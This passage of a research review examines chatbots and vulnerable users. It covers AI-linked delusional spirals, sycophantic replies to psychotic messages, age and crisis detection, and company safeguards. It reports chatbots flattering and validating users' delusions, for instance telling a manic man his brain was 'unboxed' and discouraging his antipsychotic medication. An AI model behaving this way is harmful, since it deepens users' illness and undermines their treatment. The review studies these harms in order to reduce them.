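Buck and Maheux also asked whether people agreed with 16 statements describing delusion-like experiences with AI. Depending on the statement, 13.3 to 30.7 per cent of the elevated-risk group agreed, compared with 2.8 to 14.7 per cent of the low-risk group. The relative gap was largest for the statement that AI provides facts about how others are working to harm the respondent (17.0 against 3.1 per cent).

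People can agree with a statement about AI without being delusional. The statement that drew the most agreement described AI as essentially an attempt by the powerful to control the world, which a person could believe as a political opinion. The two questionnaires also overlap. Someone who suspects strangers of plotting will score high on risk and will probably suspect plots involving AI too, even if no chatbot has ever influenced them.

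In the elevated-risk group, 15.8 per cent agreed that AI tries to read or manipulate their thoughts, and 13.7 per cent agreed that others are using it to harm them. People this suspicious of AI may be less willing than average to take a chatbot's advice. Buck and Maheux did not ask whether anyone had followed advice, so the survey is evidence of greater exposure but not of greater susceptibility.

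### A feedback loop between user and chatbot

Dohnány and colleagues argue that the user's biases and the chatbot's flaws make each other worse, so neither alone is enough to explain the reported cases. When a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot treats it as reasonable because it tends to agree and to adapt to its context. The user becomes more certain and expresses the suspicion more strongly, and that message becomes part of the conversation history that shapes the next reply. The researchers call this "bidirectional belief amplification" and compare it to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion. Chandra's ideal reasoner could spiral even without bias, so jumping to conclusions or confirmation bias would add to the risk.

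To test the idea, they simulated 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a worker whose colleagues had not invited them to lunch. The worker's level of paranoia varied between simulations. The other copy played a chatbot with one of six personalities, including one that reinforced paranoia and one that asked questions. After each ten-turn conversation, another copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

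The researchers then tested whether paranoia in one side's message predicted paranoia in the other side's next message, after adjusting for the responder's own earlier level. It did in both directions, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. If these coefficients are read as points on the rating scale, a one-point rise in the user's paranoia would add 0.45 points to the chatbot's reply, which would then add about 0.17 points to the user's next message. This effect would soon fade on its own, so for paranoia to keep growing, something else has to sustain it, such as each side's tendency to stay at the level it has already reached.

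The simulation is better evidence about chatbots than about patients, since a language model played the patient. It supports the claim that a chatbot can adopt paranoia from a user's messages, but that evidence is also limited because the researchers assigned the chatbot's personality. They describe much of their proposal as speculative.

Both halves of the proposed loop appear in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, an average of more than 20,000 messages each. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages presented the chatbot as sentient. Because the study included only people who reported harm, it cannot show how often equally long conversations end well.

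### How chatbots answer psychotic messages

People with psychosis could come to more harm from chatbots than other people, even if they are no more easily swayed, because they may receive worse replies. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2025), Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send, covering delusions, suspicion, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. They paired each with a message of similar length and structure but without the psychotic content. In August 2025, they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT, and two clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

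Someone told ChatGPT that a "cosmic council" had appointed them to guide humanity and asked what their priorities should be. Gratzer writes in *From the Editor* that ChatGPT described this as an incredible and profound calling and offered a list of priorities, beginning with unity and empathy.

Every version gave worse replies to psychotic messages than to ordinary ones. When Shen and colleagues analyzed each version separately, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages with the free version, 14 times with GPT-4o and 9 times with GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users. Their main analysis, which combined the versions in one model, gave ratios of about 26 for the free version and 8.5 for GPT-5 Auto. All these estimates are imprecise. The 43, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 113.

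The main result was an odds ratio of 26, which news reports wrongly described as bad replies being 26 times more likely. If 5 per cent of ordinary messages got a reply that was less than completely appropriate, an odds ratio of 26 would mean that about 58 per cent of psychotic messages did, roughly 12 times the rate. The odds ratio of 8.5 would correspond to about 31 per cent.

This difference alone could produce a large gap in harm. Suppose the 58 and 5 per cent were rates of bad advice, and people with and without psychosis both followed half of the bad advice they got. Those with psychosis would follow bad advice after 29 per cent of their messages and the others after 2.5 per cent, even though the two groups were equally susceptible. The real gap may be smaller, because most of what people with psychosis ask a chatbot has nothing to do with their symptoms. Those messages are easier to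 answer well, since they contain no signs of illness to recognise.

Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, said in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) that testing single messages may understate the problem, because chatbots tend to perform worse in very long conversations. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News, 2026) notes that OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time the results appeared in a journal.

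*DelusionEval* (2026) tests recent chatbots on 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and finds that the chatbots still show behaviours typical of those spirals. These histories already contain an earlier chatbot's encouragement, so they are a harder test than a fresh conversation.

Replies seem to be better for some other conditions. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, 20 doctors and psychologists played patients with depression, psychosis or adjustment disorder (a strong reaction to a stressful event). They gave ChatGPT average scores above 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and appropriateness, but rated its replies less appropriate in the psychosis scenario. A diagnosis may therefore affect both the quality of the advice and how a person responds to it.

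### A case of mania

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. His partner and a friend brought him to an emergency department after about a week of strange behaviour. He had slept about five hours over six nights and was talking rapidly. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study its link with AI. He had spent much of the week in intense conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

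The man later gave his doctors the transcript. When he asked whether he had "completed life", the chatbot's replies included "Your brain isn’t fried. It’s finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. It suggested ways to publicise his revelations and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. It also sensibly advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts.

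The patient refused the olanzapine and told staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced him, which is the clearest sign of deference in the case. But people in a manic episode often refuse medication because they do not think they are ill, so he might have refused it without the chatbot.

Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and his care plan banned ChatGPT. Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had faded. He later spent six weeks in a private hospital, where he stopped taking the drug against medical advice and still recovered.

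The illness had several other possible causes. Just before it began, he had taken about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms as well as a liquid preparation, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Lack of sleep can also trigger mania, and he was under stress from work, gambling debts and a parent's death. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. His recovery does not show whether the chatbot contributed, because he stopped using ChatGPT at about the same time as he stopped taking drugs, began to sleep and received treatment.

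The man's account suggests that he trusted the chatbot because he had used AI at home and at work for several years and had found it reliable. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that students were easier to mislead after feedback had shown them that a chatbot was usually right. When the man later put the same prompt to a different model, it suggested that he see a doctor.

Other published cases involve different combinations of illness and advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested over thousands of messages that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, so her doctors had to investigate a possible physical illness. *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman with a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder who developed delusions for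 the first time. Shah and Morrin also cite a patient who became psychotic after taking bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion. In that case, following wrong advice seems to have caused the psychosis directly, by poisoning the patient.

### What health records contain

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark. Such a search covers everyone a service has treated, whereas doctors write case reports about patients who strike them as unusual. The researchers looked for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and found them in the notes of only 126 patients. For 38 of these patients, the notes suggested that chatbot use might have worsened their illness.

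Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm with six and eating disorders with five. There were fewer than five cases each of mania, depression, anxiety, and obsessions or compulsions. These counts are not a ranking of risk, because they also depend on how many patients have each condition and how noticeable its symptoms are. For example, a patient who says ChatGPT has chosen him as a prophet is more likely to appear in the notes than one who asks it for reassurance.

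Zachary Bergson and colleagues carried out a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Twenty-eight had psychosis linked to chatbot use, 17 had used chatbots without apparent harm, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The last group suggests that delusions can involve a technology the person does not use.

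*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that 61 per cent of patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first episode, compared with 29 per cent of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are eager for an explanation of what is happening to them. This fits the idea that a chatbot has more influence while a belief is still forming. But first-episode patients are usually younger, and younger people may use chatbots more.

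The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64 per cent of the 28 cases and had rarely set off new ones. They noted that 24 of the cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. More than half of the study period came after that release, so a steady rate would have produced about 16 cases in that time. Growth in chatbot use and greater awareness among clinicians could explain at least part of the difference.

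The 28 cases amount to 0.013 per cent of the 215,712 patients, but this is not the risk of using a chatbot and could understate it. Most of those patients did not have psychosis, many may never have used a chatbot, and staff could record only what they noticed or heard about. Shah and Morrin cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure could overstate the risk, because it counts people who seem ill whether or not the chatbot affected them.

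### Benefits for patients

The Danish notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help their mental health, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. Staff have more reason to write down a problem than a useful conversation, so these figures don't show that harm and benefit are about equally common.

Dohnány and colleagues cite users who report feeling happier, gaining insight without being judged and having fewer suicidal thoughts. Buck and Maheux point to early controlled evidence that chatbots designed for treatment help people more than staying on a waiting list does, but the case reports involve general chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, told Aarhus University that he was not impressed by the trials so far and urged people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious.

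### Evidence about cause

No published experiment seems to have given psychiatric patients and other people the same right and wrong chatbot advice and compared what they did. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles on such harms, but only seven concerned psychosis, and these were mostly conceptual. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how well each supports its own conclusion, from strongest to weakest.

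| Evidence | Best-supported conclusion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matched messages to ChatGPT | Psychotic messages get worse replies | No patients took part |
| Survey of young adults | Those at elevated psychosis risk use chatbots more often | It measured everything once, by self-report |
| Health records | Clinicians see some illness that chatbot use may have worsened | Staff did not ask every patient about chatbots |
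| Chat logs and case reports | Delusions and a chatbot's agreement can develop together | Researchers chose cases that had gone badly |
| Simulated conversations | A feedback loop is possible | A language model played the patient |

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the evidence suggests ways chatbots might cause or worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do. Illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. For example, someone who is manic may want to talk at four in the morning, when nobody else is awake. Insomnia or drugs could also cause both psychosis and heavy chatbot use.

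It is still plausible that chatbots have made some patients' delusions worse. A clinician would expect the replies in the transcripts to do harm, and some patients say the replies influenced them. The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker, because most detailed reports include another likely cause and the Vanderbilt researchers rarely found that a chatbot was the trigger. The evidence is even weaker for depression, anxiety, OCD and autism.

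Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Timestamps could show whether a delusion appeared first in the patient's messages or the chatbot's, and whether heavy chatbot use began before or after the patient stopped sleeping. To find out whether patients are more easily swayed than other people, researchers could give both groups the same harmless wrong answers on subjects unrelated to the patients' symptoms or treatment.

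## Inferring vulnerability from what users say and do

A psychiatrist who wants to know whether a patient has stopped sleeping can ask. A chatbot company usually has to estimate whether a user is unwell, in crisis or under 18 from the conversation and the account. This vulnerability inference typically takes five steps:

1. The system collects signals, such as explicit statements ("I'm 14"), wording, the time of day, account data and memories of past conversations.
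2. A separate classifier, or the chatbot's own model, weighs the signals.
3. It produces a score, such as a 70 per cent chance that the user is under 18.
4. The system compares the score with a threshold that the company has chosen.
5. If the score is above the threshold, the system acts, for example by showing a helpline number or moving the account to a teen version.

A lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms.

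Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, add an earlier step of deciding whether to estimate age at all. A mother asking about her son's homework uses many of the same words as a pupil, so their system ignores a lone mention of school. When it does estimate age, it has to quote the words it relies on and work out whom they describe. If the evidence is insufficient, it labels the user an adult. OpenAI does the opposite with ChatGPT, defaulting to the safer experience when it is unsure of a user's age.

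Responding to what a user has just said is different from building a lasting profile. If a man writes that he wants to die tonight, the chatbot can respond to that message without storing anything about him, whereas a label on his account would still be there next month when he asks about something unrelated. The distinction is less clear when a chatbot remembers past chats. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that the personal traits a model can infer may accumulate over repeated conversations, so a chatbot with memory could build a profile even if nobody designed it to.

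### Traits in ordinary conversations

By 2024, researchers had shown that language models could infer personal traits from indirect clues in people's public posts. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links clues across a person's post history. The system inferred traits correctly 86.7 per cent of the time on a synthetic benchmark and 84.6 per cent on another set of post histories.

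Results from real chatbot conversations are more mixed. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that directly stated traits such as the person's age or gender, then asked Meta's open model Llama 3.3 to infer each person's traits from the rest. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

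| Trait | Llama 3.3 | Simpler statistical model | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Age matters most for protecting minors, but it was harder to infer than gender or country. Llama barely beat the simpler model at inferring age. When it did settle on the right age bracket, it typically needed 70 per cent of the person's history, compared with 5 per cent for gender or country. It did not place any of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right bracket. A company that keeps users' direct statements about themselves should do better, but people mentioned their age in only about one message in 200.

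The errors followed stereotypes. Llama tended to infer that users who asked technical questions were male and that those with contemporary interests were young. It correctly identified the gender of 89 per cent of the men but only half of the women. If an age-prediction system makes similar mistakes, it may be more likely to give a teen version to a 50-year-old who likes video games than to one who asks about pensions.

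Zaman and Garimella also tested Llama on inferring education for 212 of the Indian participants, and it scored 0.78. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the newer model Kimi K2.6 judged users from their conversations and scored 0.33 for education, well below the 0.60 from always guessing the largest group. It also fell short of the equivalent baseline for age (0.51 against 0.53), but beat it for gender and English proficiency. The comparison is rough because the participants and categories differed, but months of history probably reveal much more than one conversation.

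### Traits inside the model

A chatbot might adapt to a user's trait without being asked to infer it. Researchers look for this using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a trait from a model's internal activity. For example, *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) inserted an unfinished sentence about the user's age, gender or another trait at four points in a conversation, and used probes to predict that trait from the model's internal activity.

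Models seem to encode some information about users that doesn't appear in their answers. Earlier work found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did poorly when prompted to state users' traits. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, probes of Llama and Gemma models mostly beat the baselines in some later layers.

A probe that predicts users' traits from a model's internal activity may be detecting only the users' wording, so its success does not prove that the model has a separate representation of the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined an influential 2024 claim that models represent their users' demographics, and found that the text alone predicted the traits almost as well as the model's internal activity did.

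A model also does not necessarily use everything it represents. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compares the effects of two gender cues in a message, a writing style associated with men or women and the name at the end. Probes identified the style with more than 96 per cent accuracy, and style changed the model's answers. They identified the gender of the name with at most 72 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, and the name had no effect on the answers. A chatbot may therefore respond differently depending on how someone writes, even if its developer never built a classifier for users' traits.

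### Telling children from adults

Zhang and colleagues tested their system on 1,665 synthetic Chinese conversations in which nobody stated their age. Half of the speakers were minors. When they simply asked a Gemini model to identify the minors, it found 88 per cent of them, and 83 per cent of the speakers it flagged were minors. The full system found 90 per cent of the minors, and 94 per cent of the speakers it flagged were minors.

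In real use, far fewer than half of users are likely to be minors, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong. The full system's figures imply that it flagged about 6 per cent of the adults. If one user in nine were a minor, about 65 per cent of its flags would be right, compared with about 38 per cent for simple prompting. A real service might do better, because the researchers chose adults who were hard to tell from teenagers, such as university students. People also find such cases hard, and fifty adults who read 40 mostly difficult conversations from the test were right 73 per cent of the time.

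Young children often talk to AI instead of typing. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of American children aged 5 to 11 to three models that process sound directly. Depending on the model and the type of recording, 2.5 to 42.5 per cent of answers put the child over 13. For one set of recordings, Gemini put the child over 13 in 11.6 per cent of answers and GPT-4o in 2.5 per cent. When given only transcripts of the same speech, each put more than half of the children over 13.

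An error rate per answer can greatly understate how many children get past a check that allows retries. With background noise, Gemini was wrong in 6.1 per cent of answers, but over 27 attempts per child it judged 68 per cent of the children to be over 13 at least once. The error rate also depends on how a product treats refusals to answer. On short clips, GPT-4o was wrong in 42.5 per cent of the answers it gave. Treating every refusal as a sign of a child would lower the error rate to 14.7 per cent, while treating every refusal as a sign of an adult would raise it to 80.1 per cent.

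Stewart and colleagues found that asking for both an age and a yes-or-no answer, and treating someone as over 13 only if the two agreed, cut errors to below 3 per cent in ten of twelve tests. A stricter check would presumably also block more people who are over 13, but the researchers could not measure this because the recordings included no one over 13.

A software fault can make a tested system useless without any warning. A bug initially garbled the recordings of children sent to Gemini, which then confidently estimated their average age as 36.8 when it was actually 7.4.

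### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI and Meta now build age prediction into their products. OpenAI began introducing it to ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as account age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about.

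According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), the company automatically places people in the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. The estimate can override a date of birth given at sign-up. It can also change over time, so an adult may lose the standard version after months of using it.

Adults can appeal through the age setting on their account. An outside company, Persona, asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. If it confirms that the person is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting the account's age. OpenAI says that adults placed under teen protections by a new prediction can verify their age at any time, but that verification isn't available on every account.

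OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the system's error rates. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time, though the rate may have changed since. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of OpenAI's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

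There is no comparable figure for adults mistaken for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults stuck in the teen version, which show that the error happens but not how often. If 800 million of ChatGPT's weekly users were adults and the system wrongly flagged even 1 per cent of them, 8 million people would be affected. If it also correctly flagged 88 million minors, 92 per cent of its flags would be right. That share would fall to 69 per cent if it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of adults.

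Outsiders have little way to check any of this. Child safety experts quoted in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* called for extensive independent testing and more openness about how the safeguards work. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it collected children's data without taking proper steps to find out whether users were children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Courts have yet to decide those claims.

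### Detecting suicidal thoughts, mania and psychosis

Suicide risk seems easiest to detect when it is most severe. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) compares moderation tools, which flag harmful content, with language models instructed to sort texts by severity. Suicidal thoughts without signs of action were the hardest category, with F1 scores of 0.32 for the best model and 0.15 for OpenAI's moderation tool. The moderation tools scored above 0.7 on suicide attempts but applied that label too often. On low-risk mentions of suicide, they scored about 0.4, compared with 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

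A system gets no credit in these scores if it detects risk but misjudges its severity, so the scores may overstate how many suicidal people it misses entirely. A system that mistakes passive thoughts of suicide for active planning, for example, might still offer the right help. The hardest category also contained only 54 texts.

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) found a similar pattern in another language, with high-risk calls easier to identify than calls expressing milder suicidal thoughts. Translating the transcripts into English before classifying them also gave useful results. The researchers warn that a score averaged over all categories can hide poor detection of the people at risk. There seem to be no published figures comparing how often deployed chatbots miss suicidal users across languages, age groups or ethnic groups.

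There seem to be no published rates of missed cases and false alarms for mania and psychosis. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where available, and reported that the chatbots missed warning signs of mania, psychosis, anxiety, depression and eating disorders. Common Sense Media (2026) also found in July that the AI answers in Google Search repeatedly missed signs of children in crisis.

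A model may detect a delusion and still respond badly to it, so a poor reply does not prove that detection failed. Alerts test detection more directly. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, held risky conversations on ChatGPT accounts set up for teenagers. Parental alerts did not consistently flag these conversations, and the alerts varied across the four countries tested. Correctly identifying a user as a teenager therefore does not ensure that the system will detect a crisis.

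### Why most flags can be wrong

Severe vulnerability is rare, so even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Accuracy here includes both sensitivity, the share of vulnerable conversations the detector flags, and specificity, the share of other conversations it doesn't flag.

Suppose a company screens 300,000 conversations with a detector that has a sensitivity of 90 per cent. If one in 300 conversations involves a severely vulnerable user, the rate that Sharma and colleagues estimated for Claude, then 1,000 of them involve such a user and 299,000 do not.

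| | 95% specificity | 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable conversations flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Vulnerable conversations missed | 100 | 100 |
| Other conversations wrongly flagged | 14,950 | 2,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 5.7% | 23.1% |

Specificity would have to reach about 99.7 per cent for half of the flags to be correct. Whether a lower share is acceptable depends on what the company does with a flag. At 95 per cent specificity, there are almost 17 false alarms for every correct flag, so acting on flags does more good than harm only if the benefit to a vulnerable user is at least 17 times the harm to someone wrongly flagged. Asking the user a gentle question might meet that condition, but calling the police might not.

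Screening only conversations about personal problems would also make flags more reliable. If one in 30 of these conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, 38 per cent of flags would be correct at 95 per cent specificity. However, the detector would miss a suicidal person who was asking for help with a spreadsheet.

### Evidence from several turns

Checking a second message can make a flag much more reliable. Suppose the detector with 95 per cent specificity checks two messages in each conversation and flags the conversation only if both look worrying. If its errors on the two messages are independent, it finds 810 of the 1,000 vulnerable conversations (0.9 × 0.9) and wrongly flags about 748 others (0.05 × 0.05 × 299,000). The share of correct flags rises from 5.7 to 52 per cent.

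Errors in the same conversation are rarely independent. A novelist writing about a suicidal character will probably set off the detector repeatedly. If half of the false alarms on the first message recurred on the second, along with 95 per cent of the correct flags, only about 10 per cent of the final flags would be right. New kinds of evidence are more useful than repetition. The novelist's second chapter may add no information, but a user who first mentions hopelessness and later describes giving away possessions has shown two different signs.

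False alarms become more likely as a conversation gets longer if a single worrying message is enough to flag the whole conversation. With 95 per cent specificity on each message and independent errors, 64 per cent of ordinary 20-message conversations would trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Repeated attempts likewise gave Gemini's age check more chances to make an error, which helped the children who passed it on one of 27 attempts. A company therefore has to measure accuracy over whole conversations, since good results on single messages may not carry over.

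### Vulnerability is not susceptibility

Even a perfect detector of crisis, age or illness would not identify who is likely to follow bad advice, because no one knows whether any of these groups is more easily swayed than other people. Knowing that a user is in crisis mainly helps a company estimate how much harm a mistake could do, since it could hurt that person more.

How a user treats the chatbot may be more informative, as the Claude conversations suggested, and Nguyen and colleagues tested a detector of emotional deference based on this behavior. But someone who hands every decision to a chatbot may still reject a foolish suggestion. To train a detector of susceptibility, researchers would need records of who accepted wrong advice and who rejected it, and ordinary chat logs seldom contain that information.

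Protecting only the users flagged as vulnerable could also miss most of the people who follow bad advice. In a hypothetical service, 10 per cent of users are vulnerable and follow half of the bad advice they get, while the rest follow 40 per cent. If everyone gets the same amount of bad advice, vulnerable users account for only about 12 per cent of the times someone follows it (0.05 / 0.41). They might still suffer most of the serious harm if each mistake harms them much more.

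## Adapting a chatbot's behaviour to the user

A man who has just lost his job asks a chatbot at three in the morning whether to put his redundancy money into a friend's café, and mentions that he hasn't told his wife. The chatbot could answer as it would for anyone else, ask how he is coping, give a more cautious answer than usual, or refuse to discuss investments. The stronger responses might protect him if he is in crisis, but they would be an imposition if he just sleeps badly and has planned the café for years.

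### Six options

A company can respond to possible vulnerability in at least six ways, listed here roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Option | What triggers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same safeguards for all | Nothing | The chatbot agrees less readily with every user |
| Reply to stated risk | Something the user says in the conversation | It gives a helpline number to a man who writes that he wants to die |
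| Softer defaults | Weak signals, such as long sessions late at night | It asks how the user is sleeping before it gives advice |
| Restricted mode | An estimate that the user is under 18 | The company moves the account to a teen version |
| Rerouting | A sensitive message | A model that reasons for longer writes the reply |
| Human escalation | Signs of serious danger | A reviewer reads the chat and may contact a parent or the police |

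The order is only approximate, because duration and visibility matter too. Being switched to another model for one message may bother a user less than being kept on a teen version for months. If the chatbot changes its answers without telling users, they may never find out and so have no chance to object.

### What companies do now

OpenAI uses or has announced versions of all six. In September 2025, for example, it said it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen.

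OpenAI's rules on violence, announced on 30 October 2026, combine several of the options. They mainly concern people who might hurt others rather than people a chatbot might mislead, but they use the same methods. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), it will also be more cautious about sharing potentially dangerous information when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. OpenAI plans to apply these stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without warning signs.

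Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats.

OpenAI also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the people referred were dangerous. Human review is hard to scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

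The teen version rests on four commitments in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025): putting safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline support, neither talking down to teenagers nor treating them as adults, and setting clear expectations. ChatGPT should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, drugs and body image, and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

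When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it added rules that the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. This style resembles the "transparent" one in the experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang. Most adolescents in that experiment preferred a warm style, so some teenagers may move to a warmer competitor.

ChatGPT can address deference directly by suggesting Study Mode when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. Study Mode offers questions and steps instead of a finished answer. The feature covers schoolwork but not advice about friends or health.

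Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, which now include signs of an eating disorder. Linking is optional, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes, so a teenager with little support at home may have nobody to receive an alert. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, also reports that Common Sense Media tested the restricted mode and found failures in five key areas.

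OpenAI's rules for adults give more weight to the user's own choices. The company publishes them in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the company reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care as including attention to the circumstances of those affected.

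Care and agency can conflict. Caring about the man with the café might mean slowing him down, while respecting his agency suggests letting him spend his money as he likes. A passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, offers a way to reconcile the two values. According to the passage, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". When a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat this prediction as a decision they have already made. Similarly, the chatbot could ask the man whether he would make the same choice next week, but it should not withhold an answer because it expects him to regret investing.

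The Spec also has new guidance on using memories and past conversations. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should use what it knows about a person without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information, and should do so silently or naturally where it can. Adjusting silently can spare someone an unwelcome reminder of an old illness. But if the chatbot wrongly concludes that a user is ill and doesn't mention it, the user won't know to correct it.

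All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Other companies have responded differently to signs that a user is a minor. Anthropic restricts its Claude app to adults, and in December 2025 it said it disables accounts once it confirms they belong to someone under 18. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. An adult mistaken for a minor would therefore lose a few features on one service and the whole account on another.

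### Evidence for adapting

The main argument for adaptation is that the same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Most people who ask how long a human can survive without food are just curious, but the answer could harm someone with anorexia.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this matters. They wrote 48 questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any information about the user. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

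OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer twice on a scale from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then, with the answer unchanged, for a particular client.

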